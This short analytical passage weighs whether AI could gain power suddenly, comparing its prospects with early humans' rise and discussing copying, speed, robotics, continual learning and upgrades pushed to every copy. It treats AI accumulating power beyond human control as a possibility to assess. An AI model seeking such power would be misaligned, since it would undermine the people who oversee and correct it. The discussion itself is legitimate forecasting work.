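Early humans advanced quickly partly because they started with almost no accumulated knowledge. An AI cannot repeat that part of their rise because a written record already exists, which weakens the case for a sudden jump.

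The ability to copy AI systems and run them faster makes powerful AI more likely, but it also makes the comparison with chimpanzees less important, because neither copying nor speed depends on better thinking. People who expect AI to gain power through copying and speed need evidence about how well the copies cooperate and what equipment they control, which the history of apes doesn't provide.

AI may not always lack the advantages that early humans had. Robots could make it less dependent on people for physical work, and developers are trying to build systems that keep learning. Early humans acquired these advantages over millions of years, but an AI company could add a missing ability in one new version and give it to every copy at once.
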